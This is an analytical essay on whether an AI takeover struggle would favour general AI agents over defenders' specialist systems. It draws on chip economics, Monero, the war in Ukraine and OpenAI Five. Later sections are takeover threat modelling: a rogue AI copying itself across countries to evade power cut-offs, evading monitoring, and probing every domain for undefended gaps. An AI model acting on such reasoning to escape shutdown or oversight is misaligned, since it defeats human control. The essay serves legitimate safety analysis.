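# Would a conflict between AI and humanity favour general AI over specialist systems?

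## The engineering rule and the argument built on it

Engineers who build computing hardware choose between flexible devices, which handle many kinds of work, and specialised devices, which handle one kind much more efficiently. The usual rule is to choose flexible devices when the work keeps changing and specialised ones when it stays the same. One argument in AI safety applies this rule to an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against its will. If a struggle for control kept producing new problems, a general AI system might have an advantage over the narrower systems and tools that people would use to stop it. How far the rule supports this argument depends on details that engineers have measured fairly well for chips but nobody has measured for such a conflict.

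### Why a single-purpose chip is faster, and what it loses

A general-purpose processor, such as a laptop's central processing unit, follows a list of instructions stored in memory. For each one, it has to fetch the instruction, decode it and find the data before it can do the arithmetic. A programmer gives it a new job by changing the list. A single-purpose chip, or application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), needs little or none of this because its designers build the steps of one calculation into the circuits. Thompson and Spanuth explain in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2018) that the designers can also fit the number of parallel circuits, the memory and the numerical precision to that calculation. Designers of a general-purpose processor have to compromise across everything it might run.

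The penalty for generality can be very large. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) estimated that a small language model needs 0.89 millijoules for the arithmetic behind one token (a word or piece of a word). They then ran the same model on an Nvidia B300, a current graphics processing unit (GPU). It used 994 millijoules per token when serving one user and 347 when serving sixteen, or 1,120 and 391 times the energy of the arithmetic alone. They attribute the excess to layers of software and programmable hardware, and to moving data in and out of external memory. A GPU is already fairly specialised compared with a laptop processor. In simulation, their own design, which fixes one model architecture in the circuits, uses 3.4 times the energy of the arithmetic. Nobody has manufactured the chip, and they estimate that better-tuned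 software would close about half of the gap between the GPU and their designs.

A chip's design is fixed once the factory makes it. In an extreme case, the start-up Taalas has wired a single language model into a chip. Ljubisa Bajic of Taalas says in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip produces text nearly ten times as fast as the best alternative. Users can make small adjustments to the model, but a different model needs a different chip. The model dated from July 2024 (Willison, 2026, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*), so it was already about 19 months old when Taalas announced the chip in February 2026. Making a chip more programmable can help it fit later models, but gives up some of the efficiency that justified building it. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of the field, describes this trade-off for one older family of neural networks.

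Specialised software can fail in the same way. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had an AI coding agent write hundreds of programs for SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Each program handled one family of formulas. On one family, the specialist scored about 10,000 times worse than the best general program because of a single test formula, which had its variables renamed and its clauses reordered. The agent had seen nothing like it in training, and the specialist scored better than the general program when that formula was excluded.

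The balance between general-purpose and specialised machines has shifted over time. ENIAC, completed in 1946, could in theory compute anything, but its operators had to rewire it by hand for even a slightly different calculation. John von Neumann's stored-program design removed the need for rewiring. In 1969 the Japanese firm Busicom asked Intel for a calculator chip, and Intel decided to make a programmable one, the 4004, which became the first commercial general-purpose processor on a single chip. For decades afterwards such processors improved so quickly that specialised chips soon lost any lead they had. Then progress slowed, and specialised chips became attractive again. Thompson and Spanuth cite official US figures that put the annual rise in performance per dollar at 48% in 2000–2004 and only 8% in 2008–2013.

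### When specialising pays

Thompson and Spanuth compare the total performance a buyer gets from two ways of spending the same money. The buyer can choose one specialised chip, which is fast from the first day and never improves, or a series of general-purpose chips over Y years, each better than the last. If general-purpose chips improve at a continuous rate g, the specialised chip delivers more in total when its initial speed advantage is at least (e^(gY) − 1)/(gY). Y depends on how many chips the fixed design cost is spread across, which is about $30 million with older manufacturing technology. A chip ten times as fast as its general rival needs a production run of about 167,000 to break even at the 48% rate of improvement, and 27,000 at 8%. For a chip only twice as fast, the figures are about 1,000,000 and 81,000.

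These numbers hold only if the task stays the same. Putting Thompson and Spanuth's inputs back into their formula gives a Y of about nine years for the run of 167,000 chips and about 46 years for the run of 27,000, and few calculations stay fixed for 46 years. Thompson and Spanuth discuss change separately, in words, saying that when the calculations behind an application change often, each specialised design goes out of date before its owners can spread the cost.

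They describe two other obstacles unrelated to the chip's speed. Many small users may together need a specialised chip but fail to organise to pay for it. A buyer also has to foresee what the chip will be used for. In interviews, even sophisticated computing companies were very unsure whether a redesign would work at all. Governments and firms preparing against a common opponent could run into both problems.

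Some work is also hard to specialise for, even when demand is plentiful. The standard example is a database that processes bank transactions, because the transactions arrive in an unpredictable order and processing them in parallel is risky (an account may cover either of two withdrawals but not both). This unpredictability reduces a specialist system's advantage, and a change of task removes it until a new design is ready.

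### A break-even model

A simpler calculation puts the changes themselves at the centre. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any conflict.

Suppose a generalist produces one unit of output a month whatever the task. A specialist produces s units a month at the task it was made for, with s greater than 1. Every T months the task changes, and the specialist's owners then need L months to build, retrain and deploy a replacement. L is the retooling time. While they retool, they get only a fraction r of the generalist's output. Over one cycle the specialist yields rL + s(T − L) and the generalist yields T, so the specialist wins on average when

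T > L(s − r)/(s − 1).

In this example, L = 12 months and r = 0, which means the specialist is useless during retooling. Twelve months is a plausible order of magnitude for chips, because Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives the usual time to design an ASIC from scratch as a year and a half to two years.

| Specialist's advantage (s) | Retooling time (L) | Time between changes needed for the specialist to win |
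|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 36 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 13.3 months |
| 100 | 12 months | 12.1 months |
| 10 | 6 months | 6.7 months |

When the specialist is only slightly more productive than the generalist, a small further gain lowers the threshold a lot. Once it is ten times as productive, another factor of ten lowers the threshold only from 13.3 months to 12.1, while halving the retooling time halves the threshold. As long as the specialist does no better than the generalist during retooling, no productivity advantage can bring the threshold below the retooling time, L. So a defender with an excellent specialist should worry much less about improving it than about how fast it can be replaced.

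Retooling times vary widely. Bajic says that Taalas can turn a new model into a chip in two months. With a tenfold advantage, that would put the threshold at about 2.2 months, although the age of the model in Taalas's first product is a reason for some caution about the two-month figure. OpenAI took a middle course with its Jalapeño chip. *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia systems used for comparison, and nine months from initial design to sending the design to the factory. If every new model required a new chip, an advantage that small would be worthwhile only with at least 19 to 27 months between changes. But OpenAI kept the chip programmable, and within two months its engineers, working with an AI coding tool, had three models running well that were not in the original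 plan. A retooling time L of two months lowers the threshold to between four and six months.

In software the retooling time can fall to hours. The SAT specialists of Green and colleagues took an average of an hour and a half and $37 each to build, and they beat the best general program for their family by a factor of about five, including the time needed to check the answers. On those figures the threshold is under two hours. This is close to a best case for specialists, because a computer can check every SAT answer and time every program, and most problems in a conflict allow neither. Even so, in simulations, building a specialist was the best policy for most families only when there were more than about 2,000 formulas to solve. A flexible AI system wrote these specialist programs, so general AI can shorten the retooling time of everything else for whichever side has access to it.

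The model overstates the generalist's performance by assuming that it starts each new task at full output. If the generalist instead needs three months to become competent, and produces nothing until then, the threshold falls. With a 12-month retooling time, it falls only slightly for a specialist with a tenfold advantage, from 13.3 months to 13, but for a specialist with an advantage of 1.5 it falls from 36 months to 30.

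A more serious problem is that the model compares averages. With s = 10, L = 12 and T = 20, the specialist produces four times as much as the generalist over each cycle, but it produces nothing for 12 months out of every 20. A cloud-computing company could tolerate those gaps, but a defender might lose everything during the first one. Keeping a general system in reserve would fill the gaps, if the defender has the resources for both.

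### The argument in four premises

Applying the rule from chips to a conflict requires defining some terms. A specialist system is a device, program or model built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. A general AI agent is a single AI system that can plan, act and use tools across many kinds of task, including some it was not trained for. Defenders are the people, institutions and AI systems trying to prevent or reverse an AI takeover. A domain is one field of the conflict, such as cyber security, biology, persuasion or physical force. A changing workload is a series of tasks whose nature changes over time, so a system suited to one task may not suit the next.

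The argument then has four premises:

1. Flexible systems win when tasks change faster than specialists can be retooled.
2. A struggle for control over humanity's future would change tasks that fast.
3. Frontier AI, the most capable AI of its time, is flexible in the required sense.
4. Defenders could not retool or coordinate their specialist systems in time.

If all four hold, such a struggle favours the general AI agent.

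The engineering rule is that flexible systems win under rapid change. This follows arithmetically within the break-even model, but outside the model it holds only if the two sides have roughly comparable resources. A large enough group of defenders could win even if each of its machines were less effective than each of its opponent's.

The claim about the pace of a struggle supports the argument only if the task changes in ways that make the defenders' existing systems unsuitable. Having little time to choose each action is not enough, because the task may stay the same. A program that blocks malicious network traffic may have a millisecond for each decision but face the same kind of decision for years, which is ideal work for a specialist.

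Flexibility covers at least two abilities. One is adaptation speed, or how quickly a system becomes competent at a new task. The other is breadth across tasks the system can already do, which gives its owner transferable capacity, meaning resources that can move between domains during the conflict. For example, computers running a general AI agent can switch from writing software to writing propaganda as soon as they receive new instructions, while a chip or model made for one job mostly sits idle when that job disappears.

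The claim about defenders concerns both retooling time and organisation. Defenders who already have the right specialist system need only deploy it, and may lose very little time. They may also be able to combine specialists. Green and colleagues assembled a general-purpose program from more than a hundred of their early SAT specialists, and it won its track at the 2026 SAT Competition. But those specialists all worked on one well-defined problem and belonged to one research group, whereas the defenders in a real conflict would include rival companies and governments.

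The opposing thesis is that at any task, a system built for it beats a general one with similar resources, so defenders can stop a general AI agent by fielding a better specialist in each domain.

Supporters of the takeover argument can accept that specialists are better at fixed tasks. They dispute that better specialists would make the defence succeed, because they expect the tasks to change before the defenders can adapt their systems. In the break-even model, a specialist with a tenfold advantage still loses if its task changes every year and retooling takes a year.

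Their opponents mostly dispute the premises about the pace of change and the slowness of defenders. They argue that stopping a rogue AI is a single task that people can prepare for in advance, and that retooling is getting cheaper. A few go further, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who claimed in a 2019 exchange, reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, that specialised machines always beat general ones. Taken literally, that claim also contradicts the engineering rule. Critics of the premise about frontier AI include Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), who argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that finite resources favour specialisation, although they would also judge an AI by how fast it adapts to new tasks. But a machine with a single goal may still need broad competence to achieve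 it. If stopping a rogue AI is such a goal, the defenders' best "specialist" could be another general AI agent.

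## How conflict changes the tasks each side faces

The takeover argument holds only if a struggle for control changes the tasks each side faces faster than defenders can retool. Descriptions of such a struggle tend to present it as adversarial, novel and fast. These are separate properties, and they do not all favour the same kind of system.

### Adversarial, novel and fast

A task is adversarial when an opponent chooses it to do the most damage. Suppose defenders have specialist systems in nine of ten domains, each ten times as productive as a generalist, and nothing in the tenth. If tasks were spread evenly across the domains, the specialists would average nine times the generalist's output. But an opponent will choose only tasks in the tenth domain, where the defenders produce nothing. The worst case therefore matters more than the average if the opponent can find the gap and has the means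 to exploit it.

Having an opponent is not enough to favour general AI, though. Chess is adversarial, yet programs that can only play chess have beaten the best human players for decades. The rules of chess never change, so an opponent can only create the kinds of positions that the program's builders prepared for.

A task is novel when little past data bears on it. Tasks can be novel without an opponent, as in the first weeks of a new disease. Every system that learns from examples does worse on novel tasks, and a general system's performance drops less only if something it learned from other tasks carries over.

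"Fast" can mean that the task changes often, which favours flexible systems, or that there is little time to decide, which favours systems built in advance. A car's airbag controller, for example, has a few hundredths of a second to decide whether to inflate the bag. A general AI agent that reasons for several seconds before acting could not replace the controller, although it might design a good one.

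### Monero changes its puzzle

Monero, a cryptocurrency designed for privacy, provides an unusually clear example of people changing a task to defeat specialised hardware. Like Bitcoin, it pays "miners" to run computers that guess the solution to a mathematical puzzle. Monero's developers want ordinary computers to do this work because they fear that a few owners of specialised machines would otherwise control the network. When such machines appear, the developers can change the puzzle.

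Monero's developers changed its puzzle in April 2018, after the manufacturer Bitmain announced the Antminer X3, an ASIC miner built for that puzzle. The hashrate fell from just over 1 billion guesses per second to a low of 157 million, CryptoGlobe (2018) reported, though some of the missing miners may only have been slow to update their software. The developers changed the puzzle again in October 2018 and March 2019, according to the online explainer *RandomX*. Early figures from CryptoGlobe (2019) showed the hashrate falling by 83% after the March change, from 1.3 billion to 210 million. A fall that large suggests that specialised machines had come back. If the October change had disabled all the older machines, manufacturers must have retooled within five months.

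The developers were therefore changing the task about every six months, and specialist chips still seem to have taken most of the work in between. In late 2019 they switched to RandomX, an algorithm that makes each miner run randomly generated programs, so chip designers have no single calculation to build into the circuits. The idea was that anyone making an ASIC would have to "basically reimplement an entire CPU", the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer (quoted in FXStreet, 2019). Howard Chu, a RandomX developer, predicted that ordinary processors would keep their lead for at least three to five years (cryptonewz, 2019).

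Bitmain's first machine for RandomX, the Antminer X5, went on sale in September 2023, nearly four years after the switch. Riccardo Spagni, formerly Monero's lead developer, described it as a board carrying several RISC-V processors, not an ASIC, CriptoNoticias reported. RISC-V is an open design for general-purpose chips. The X5's successor, the X9, also contains RISC-V cores, but Bitmain designed these for RandomX, according to *Bitmain Antminer X9 1 MH/s RandomX Monero ASIC Miner*, a page from the vendor Million Miner.

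These machines do outperform desktop computers. Kryptex's *ASIC Bitmain Antminer X5*, a page from a company that pools miners' work, equates one X5 with 30 Intel desktop processors and puts its power use at about a third of theirs. Bitmain rates the X9 at 2.47 joules per thousand guesses, about seven times as efficient as those Intel chips. The Intel chips date from 2020, so a comparison with newer processors would show a smaller advantage.

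The programs in RandomX are random, but they all come from the same generator and make similar demands on memory, which gave Bitmain something stable to specialise in. Even so, making the miner run a different program each time kept specialist machines away for years, while altering one fixed calculation had kept them away for only a few months at a time. The machines that finally arrived closely resembled general-purpose processors.

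The developers released RandomX 2.0 on 25 March 2026, about three months before the first X9s were due to ship. According to CoinPro's *Monero Under Pressure*, the new version reduces the advantage of both Bitmain machines without disabling them. Hugo Quinteiro, the expert it quotes, expects Bitmain to respond with new optimisations and warns that every further change burdens the whole network.

Monero's developers could change the task because the people running the network accepted their software. Defenders against an AI takeover would have some of the same power, since they own most of the networks and data centres. They could replace passwords, software and machines that an attacker's plan depended on. These changes would work well against an attacker that had prepared for one particular set-up, but much less well against a general AI agent with a high adaptation speed. They might also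 disable some of the defenders' own specialist systems.

### Guided shells and drones in Ukraine

No one sets the rules in a war, so each side can change the tasks the other faces. Excalibur is an American artillery shell that uses GPS satellite signals to steer itself to coordinates the crew enters before firing. Russian units learned to drown out those signals or imitate them.

The share of Excalibur shells that hit their targets fell from 55% in January 2023 to 6% in August, while the cost of each successful strike rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million. These New York Times figures, summarised by Kyiv Post, came from a report covering nearly 3,000 shells. Confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by the Washington Post showed a similar fall, from over 50% to under 10% within months. They came with the caveat that crews fired far fewer shells towards the end and that nobody observed where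 many of them landed. *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (Patt, 2024), testimony to a US congressional committee, gave a steeper decline, from 70% to 6% in six weeks. The slower decline has better support because it rests on dated records of observed shots. Kyiv Post raises other possible causes, such as inaccurate coordinates and crews skipping the lengthy calculations. These could account for part of the fall, but other satellite-guided weapons lost accuracy in the same period.

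The JDAM is a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. According to the Washington Post, the bombs surprised Russian forces in February 2023, but their hit rate dropped within weeks. Ukraine received a version more resistant to jamming in May. Russia stepped up its jamming over the summer, and accuracy was lowest in July. Even so, the hit rate was above 60% for much of the year, so a regularly updated specialist system kept most of its value.

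Ukrainian crews went back from guided Excalibur shells to ordinary ones. Ukraine's commanders also asked for old unguided rockets, which are less precise but have no satellite link to attack. One guided weapon, the small GBU-39 bomb dropped from aircraft, still hit its target nearly 90% of the time, although Ukraine had been using it for only about five months when the last assessment was written. Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that still worked to become less effective within a year.

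Drones have gone through many more of these cycles. The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025) says that a new battlefield technology lasted about seven months in 2022, five or six in 2023, three or four in 2024, and only four to six weeks by early 2025. In summer 2025 the drone analyst Samuel Bendett put the cycle for drones and counter-drone defences at between two weeks and three months, according to the think tank CEPA. The Canadian Press' *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (2026) reports that a French parliamentary committee has since put the average time to develop a countermeasure at six weeks. These figures measure slightly different things, but they suggest that the cycles stopped getting shorter some time in 2025.

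The changes have been large. In 2023 most small attack drones used two radio bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, which draws on interviews with 38 soldiers, manufacturers and officials, found that by 2025 they were spread from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and jamming units needed far more equipment to cover the range. Both armies then began controlling drones through a long optical fibre, which leaves no radio signal to jam. The defenders' task changed from jamming drones to knocking them down, and Ukrainian units built cheap interceptor drones to do it. The Lowy Institute reports that Russian crews responded by flying higher, repainting their drones and fitting sensors that trigger evasive manoeuvres.

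Russia also made some of its attack drones faster by giving them jet engines. *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (Vivdych, 2026) describes the result as a contest over reaction time. At the start of summer 2026, nearly half of these drones were getting through. *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) reports that a few months later Ukraine was intercepting 77.4%. The new weapon changed Ukraine's task and left less time for each decision. Ukraine needed flexibility to design a new defence, but the defence itself has to act quickly and do one thing well.

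The war supports the claim that conflict can change tasks within weeks, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that specialists lose as a result. Nearly all the drones, jammers and interceptors are specialised, and the flexible part of each army is the soldiers, programmers and engineers who keep producing new specialised systems. According to Patt, Ukrainian units with their own programmers get about 50% efficiency from their drones, while units that have to wait for a company to change the software struggle to reach 20%. He does not define efficiency, so the exact ratio means little, but the comparison fits the break-even model, in which a short retooling time is worth more than a better machine.

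Getting approval also adds to retooling time. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs a charity supplying technology to the Ukrainian army, told The Strategist that certifying a mobile drone repair workshop took nine months, even though her own team had written the criteria. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who once chaired Ukraine's AI committee, disagreed with the emphasis on adaptation. He told the same publication that innovation was not decisive and that the real competition was to produce more. If he is right, a side with enough factories can still compete even if it adapts somewhat slowly.

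### A game that kept changing

Separating the machine from its human engineers is harder in a war than in a video game. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI trained a program, OpenAI Five, by having it play against copies of itself, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions. It could play only with 17 of the 117 characters and without several items.

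*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a game-playing program that trained for ten months while both the game and the program's design kept changing. Valve, the game's publisher, regularly altered the rules, and the engineers added parts of the game to the training and redesigned the program's neural network. More than twenty times, or about once every two weeks, the engineers built a new network that behaved as nearly as possible like the old one and then resumed training, a procedure they called "surgery". They moved to a new version of the game only eight days before the program played the champions.

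To measure what surgery had saved, the team trained a second program from scratch on the final version of the game. This took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days of computing. (One petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at a million billion operations a second.) The original had used about 770 petaflop/s-days, much of it on versions of the game and program that the team later replaced. The team roughly estimated that starting again after each of twenty major changes would have stretched the project from 10 months to 40. Changes came every two weeks and retraining took two months, so a specialist retrained from scratch would always have been out of date.

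Surgery solved that problem, but a freshly trained program won more than 98% of its games against the repeatedly modified one. A defender who keeps patching an old specialist system may therefore stay in the contest but perform much worse than a new design could.

OpenAI Five also shows how much faster a system can act than learn. It chose an action about seven and a half times a second and reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the roughly 250 milliseconds typical for people. If it had played continuously, it would have chosen about nine million actions between one surgery and the next. It could act that quickly because it had already done the slower work of learning what to do.

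After the championship match, OpenAI let the public play against the program for four days to see whether inventive opponents could find reliable ways to beat it. Of 3,193 teams, 29 beat it, winning 42 of 7,257 games between them. OpenAI counted abandoned games as wins for the program, but excluding them lowers its win rate only from 99.4% to about 99.0%. Earlier versions had been easier to exploit because they looked for large group fights early on. A team that avoided those fights could build up a lead, and the program had no way to recover. Further training largely fixed this.

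That is a good record for a specialist, but the test was lenient in two ways. Valve was not changing the game to defeat the program, and most of what the program had learned still applied after each update. The public also had only four days to look for weaknesses, whereas researchers who later trained programs specifically to beat a superhuman Go program found ways to do so reliably.

### Too little data, and disputed aims

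OpenAI Five could practise by playing as many games as its owners could afford to run, but nobody can rehearse a war that way. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay based an argument on this difference in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), an article in *International Security*.

Goldfarb and Lindsay treat AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction, which means using available information to fill in what is missing. A decision also needs data to predict from, and judgement about which outcomes matter and which mistakes would be worse. As the cost of prediction falls, data and judgement become more valuable. Both tend to be scarce in war, because enemies hide and deceive, situations seldom recur, and governments disagree about their aims or revise them during the fighting. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to do well at routine military work such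 as logistics, where data are plentiful and the aim is clear, and badly at command. They also expect opponents to attack the data and confuse the judgement on which the other side's AI depends. They conclude that AI makes people more important in war.

They were writing mainly about systems that make one kind of prediction from past examples. Such a system is vulnerable when an opponent does something new, which supports the takeover argument. A general AI agent would also lack data, since nobody has fought this kind of conflict before, but it can look for information, test its guesses and change its plan. That gives it an advantage only if it learns faster than its opponents can mislead it. An AI attempting a takeover would also have to predict how millions of people and many governments would react to an unprecedented event, and it might not get a second attempt if it guessed wrong.

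Goldfarb and Lindsay assume that AI serves people and that people supply the aims. An AI trying to take control would have its own aims and would not need to wait for a cabinet or a court to settle them. The defenders would still have to agree on how much evidence justifies shutting down a data centre, and on who bears the cost of a false alarm. Better prediction would not settle these disputes. A shortage of judgement could therefore affect mostly the defenders, even if they had excellent specialist systems.

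### Tasks that barely change

Critics of the takeover argument can reasonably reply that defenders do not have to keep up with every change, because some defensive tasks stay the same whatever the opponent does. A computer without electricity does not run, however capable its software. Building a nuclear weapon requires particular materials, which guards can lock up. An air filter traps particles because of their physical properties, whichever germ they carry. A mathematical proof that a program never shows one user another user's files covers every possible input, including those no attacker has thought of yet.

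An opponent cannot change the physics or mathematics behind these defences, so a new form of attack at that point does not make them obsolete. Defenders can also prepare them years in advance, so retooling time hardly matters. For such tasks, a specialist system keeps its full efficiency advantage, and a general system's flexibility is worth very little.

An opponent can go around defences it cannot break. The drones on optical fibres in Ukraine have stayed immune to jamming, so their opponents began shooting them down instead. A thief who cannot break into a vault may deceive the guard, and someone with a stolen password can read files without violating anything the proof guarantees. The proof also assumes that the computer's hardware behaves as described.

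Cutting the power is harder to avoid, because every AI system needs electricity. But somebody has to know which machines the AI is running on, decide to switch them off and reach them in time. If the AI has copied itself to computers in many countries, the defenders have to find the copies, and the AI can change where they have to look by moving again. A fixed defence is therefore most useful when every route to the attacker's goal passes through it and the defenders have agreed beforehand on when to use it.

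### Which parts of a takeover struggle fit

The workload changes most where each side can see the other's last move and respond to it. This happens in attacking and defending computer networks, evading monitoring, trying to influence the public, and fighting with drones and jammers. The workload changes little in guarding materials, filtering air and switching off machines whose location is known. Tasks such as blocking malicious traffic or intercepting a drone fall in between, because each decision needs a fast system built beforehand, but its owners have to rebuild it whenever the opponent changes methods.

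The length of the conflict matters as much as the domain. If an attempted takeover succeeded or failed within a week, neither side would have time to develop and deploy a countermeasure, even at the pace of the war in Ukraine, so the tasks would not keep changing. The outcome would depend on whether the attacker could find one task for which the defenders had prepared nothing. Generality would help the attacker mainly by letting it look for such a gap in every domain at once.

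A struggle lasting months or years would involve many changes, but it would also give the defenders time to build new specialist systems, as both armies in Ukraine have done. The claim about pace is most convincing if the struggle is long enough to include several changes, if it is fought mainly in contested domains, and if the defenders retool more slowly than their opponent changes the task. Defenders may well be that slow, since certifying a repair workshop took nine months in a country at war.

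## What kind of generality the argument needs

The premise that frontier AI is flexible could mean that it already has many skills or that it learns new ones quickly. If a struggle for control keeps producing tasks that nobody has met before, existing skills may help very little, so the premise is mainly about how fast AI learns.

### Having skills and acquiring them

The AI researcher François Chollet built his account of intelligence on this distinction. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" across some range of tasks. By this definition, a system is intelligent to the extent that it can become competent in unfamiliar situations with little practice and little built-in knowledge. Great skill at a single task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data. OpenAI Five, for example, could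 beat the world champions at Dota 2 but could not play even a simple game like draughts.

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) along two axes. The first is whether the AI can already do tasks or can learn to do them. The second is the range of tasks: anything, anything important, anything people can do, or only the important things people can do. They think "general" is the wrong word for any goal that AI could reach. They instead propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning AI that could learn to beat people at any task people do, and could also learn useful tasks people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills.

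An AI that met this standard would also satisfy the premise about frontier AI. It would need to learn whatever tasks a conflict made important, but not everything a computer could conceivably do. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "general" means, and the rest is about whether one system can learn quickly in many domains without being much worse than a specialist in each.

The break-even model gives some idea of how fast is fast enough. Suppose the generalist takes A months to learn each new task, and neither system produces anything until it is ready. With the specialist's advantage s and retooling time L as before, and A shorter than L, the generalist comes out ahead when the time between changes, T, satisfies

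A < T < (sL − A)/(s − 1).

Suppose a specialist system has a tenfold advantage over a generalist but takes 12 months to retool, while the generalist takes three months to learn a new task. The generalist then wins if the task changes every 3 to 13 months. If the task changes every six weeks, as it has for drones in Ukraine, neither system produces anything. If the generalist can learn in a day, it wins at any interval from a day to about 13 months. If the specialist's owners can retool as fast as the generalist can learn, the generalist doesn't win at any interval.

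Breadth still matters when an opponent switches between tasks that the generalist already knows, because A is then close to zero and the generalist loses almost no time. Most conflicts would mix familiar and unfamiliar tasks, so a generalist would sometimes have an advantage even if it learned slowly.

### What LeCun and Hassabis disagree about

LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, said more bluntly on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS" because human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to the people who have it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every environment a computer could simulate.

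Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it learns. He claimed that human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, the mathematical idealisation of a computer that can run any program. He argued that they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so in practice they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

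Both sides could be right about this without resolving whether a conflict would favour general AI. Hassabis's claim depends on having enough time, which a side under attack may not have. Most of the problems that LeCun and his co-authors say people cannot handle would never come up in a struggle for control.

Their exchange about chess is more useful. LeCun pointed out that people are bad at chess compared with machines because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis replied that it was amazing people had invented chess at all, along with modern science and the 747. People also wrote the programs that beat them at chess, so a general intelligence can build a specialist that outperforms it.

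### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues give several arguments for expecting specialists to win, and the most mathematical one uses the "no free lunch" theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved it in 1997 for methods of searching for the best solution to a problem. Averaged over all possible problems, all such methods perform equally well, as long as none checks the same solution twice.

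A small example shows why. Each of three closed boxes either contains a coin or is empty, which gives eight possible arrangements, and a searcher may open two boxes. Whichever box the searcher opens first contains a coin in four of the eight arrangements. Whichever box they open second contains a coin in two of the remaining four. Every method therefore finds at least one coin in six of the eight arrangements. A cleverer method can't do better, because opening one box reveals nothing about the others.

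That changes when some arrangements are more likely than others. If coins are usually in the left-hand box, a searcher who starts on the left does better than one who starts on the right, and does worse only in arrangements that seldom occur. The real world has many such regularities. Objects stay where people leave them, similar materials behave in similar ways, and most computer programs reuse the same few ideas. A learning system that exploits these regularities can beat another system on every task anyone will give it, and fall behind only on problems that amount to random noise.

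So the theorem shows that every good learner relies on assumptions about its problems. It does not show that those assumptions must be as narrow as "this is a protein" or "this is network traffic", or that a specialist must beat a generalist at any particular task.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This separate argument needs two assumptions that the theorem does not establish, namely that the number of tasks is enormous and that what the system learns from one task is of no use in the others. A conflict would involve a limited number of tasks, and many of them would draw on the same abilities, such as writing software or understanding what an opponent wants.

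Their third mathematical point is that planning is intractable in the worst case, meaning that for some problems the computation needed grows too fast to be practical as the problem gets bigger. Designers of a specialist system can avoid the hard cases by restricting the environments it has to handle. That works well in a factory, where the owner controls the environment, but in a conflict the opponent has reason to create the cases the designers ruled out.

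### When one task gets in the way of another

A better argument for specialisation comes from experience with training neural networks. Training improves a network's performance by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, a little at a time. When one network learns two tasks, an adjustment that improves the first may make the second worse, or the tasks may compete for the network's limited capacity. Researchers call this negative transfer, and it would make a general network worse than a specialist of the same size.

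When tasks share some structure, though, practice at one improves performance at another, and a general system can then beat a specialist that has little data on its own task. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge this benefit. Whether training on many tasks helps or hurts depends on the tasks, so negative transfer gives no general reason to expect specialists to win in a conflict. Negative transfer is also likely to matter least for new tasks, because nobody has yet collected the data a specialist would need to do better.

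Many large AI models reduce the problem by sending each input through only some of their weights, so different parts of the model can specialise. Goldfeder and colleagues treat this as evidence that specialisation works better even inside supposedly general systems. That is a reasonable description of how the models work, but the takeover argument concerns what the whole system can do. If an attacker had a hundred specialised parts and could switch between them in a fraction of a second, defenders would still have to treat it as a general system.

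### Generalists in nature

They also argue from ecology. They cite research describing a generalist species as one whose traits suit several environments but are never the best combination for any of them. They conclude that we should expect limited resources and competition to produce specialisation.

This is a good description of what happens in a fairly stable environment. The biologist Richard Levins studied changing ones, most fully in *Evolution in Changing Environments* (1968). Populations grow by multiplication, so one disastrous year can cancel several good ones. Suppose a specialist's numbers triple in wet years and fall to a tenth in dry ones, while a generalist's grow by 20% every year. After one wet year and one dry year, the specialist has 30% of its original numbers and the generalist has 144%, even though the specialist's numbers multiply by more on a simple average of the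 two years (1.55 against 1.2).

Defenders who could lose everything during a single gap are in a similar position to the specialist species. But Levins also found that a mixture of specialists can do better than a generalist if the environments are so different that a compromise does badly in all of them. For defenders, that would mean keeping several specialist systems ready, including some that are useless most of the time.

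Experiments with microbes and other fast-breeding organisms broadly support the theory. In a 2002 review, the biologist Rees Kassen found that populations usually evolved into specialists in constant conditions and into generalists when conditions varied over time. In his own experiments, algae kept alternately in light and darkness evolved to grow well in both.

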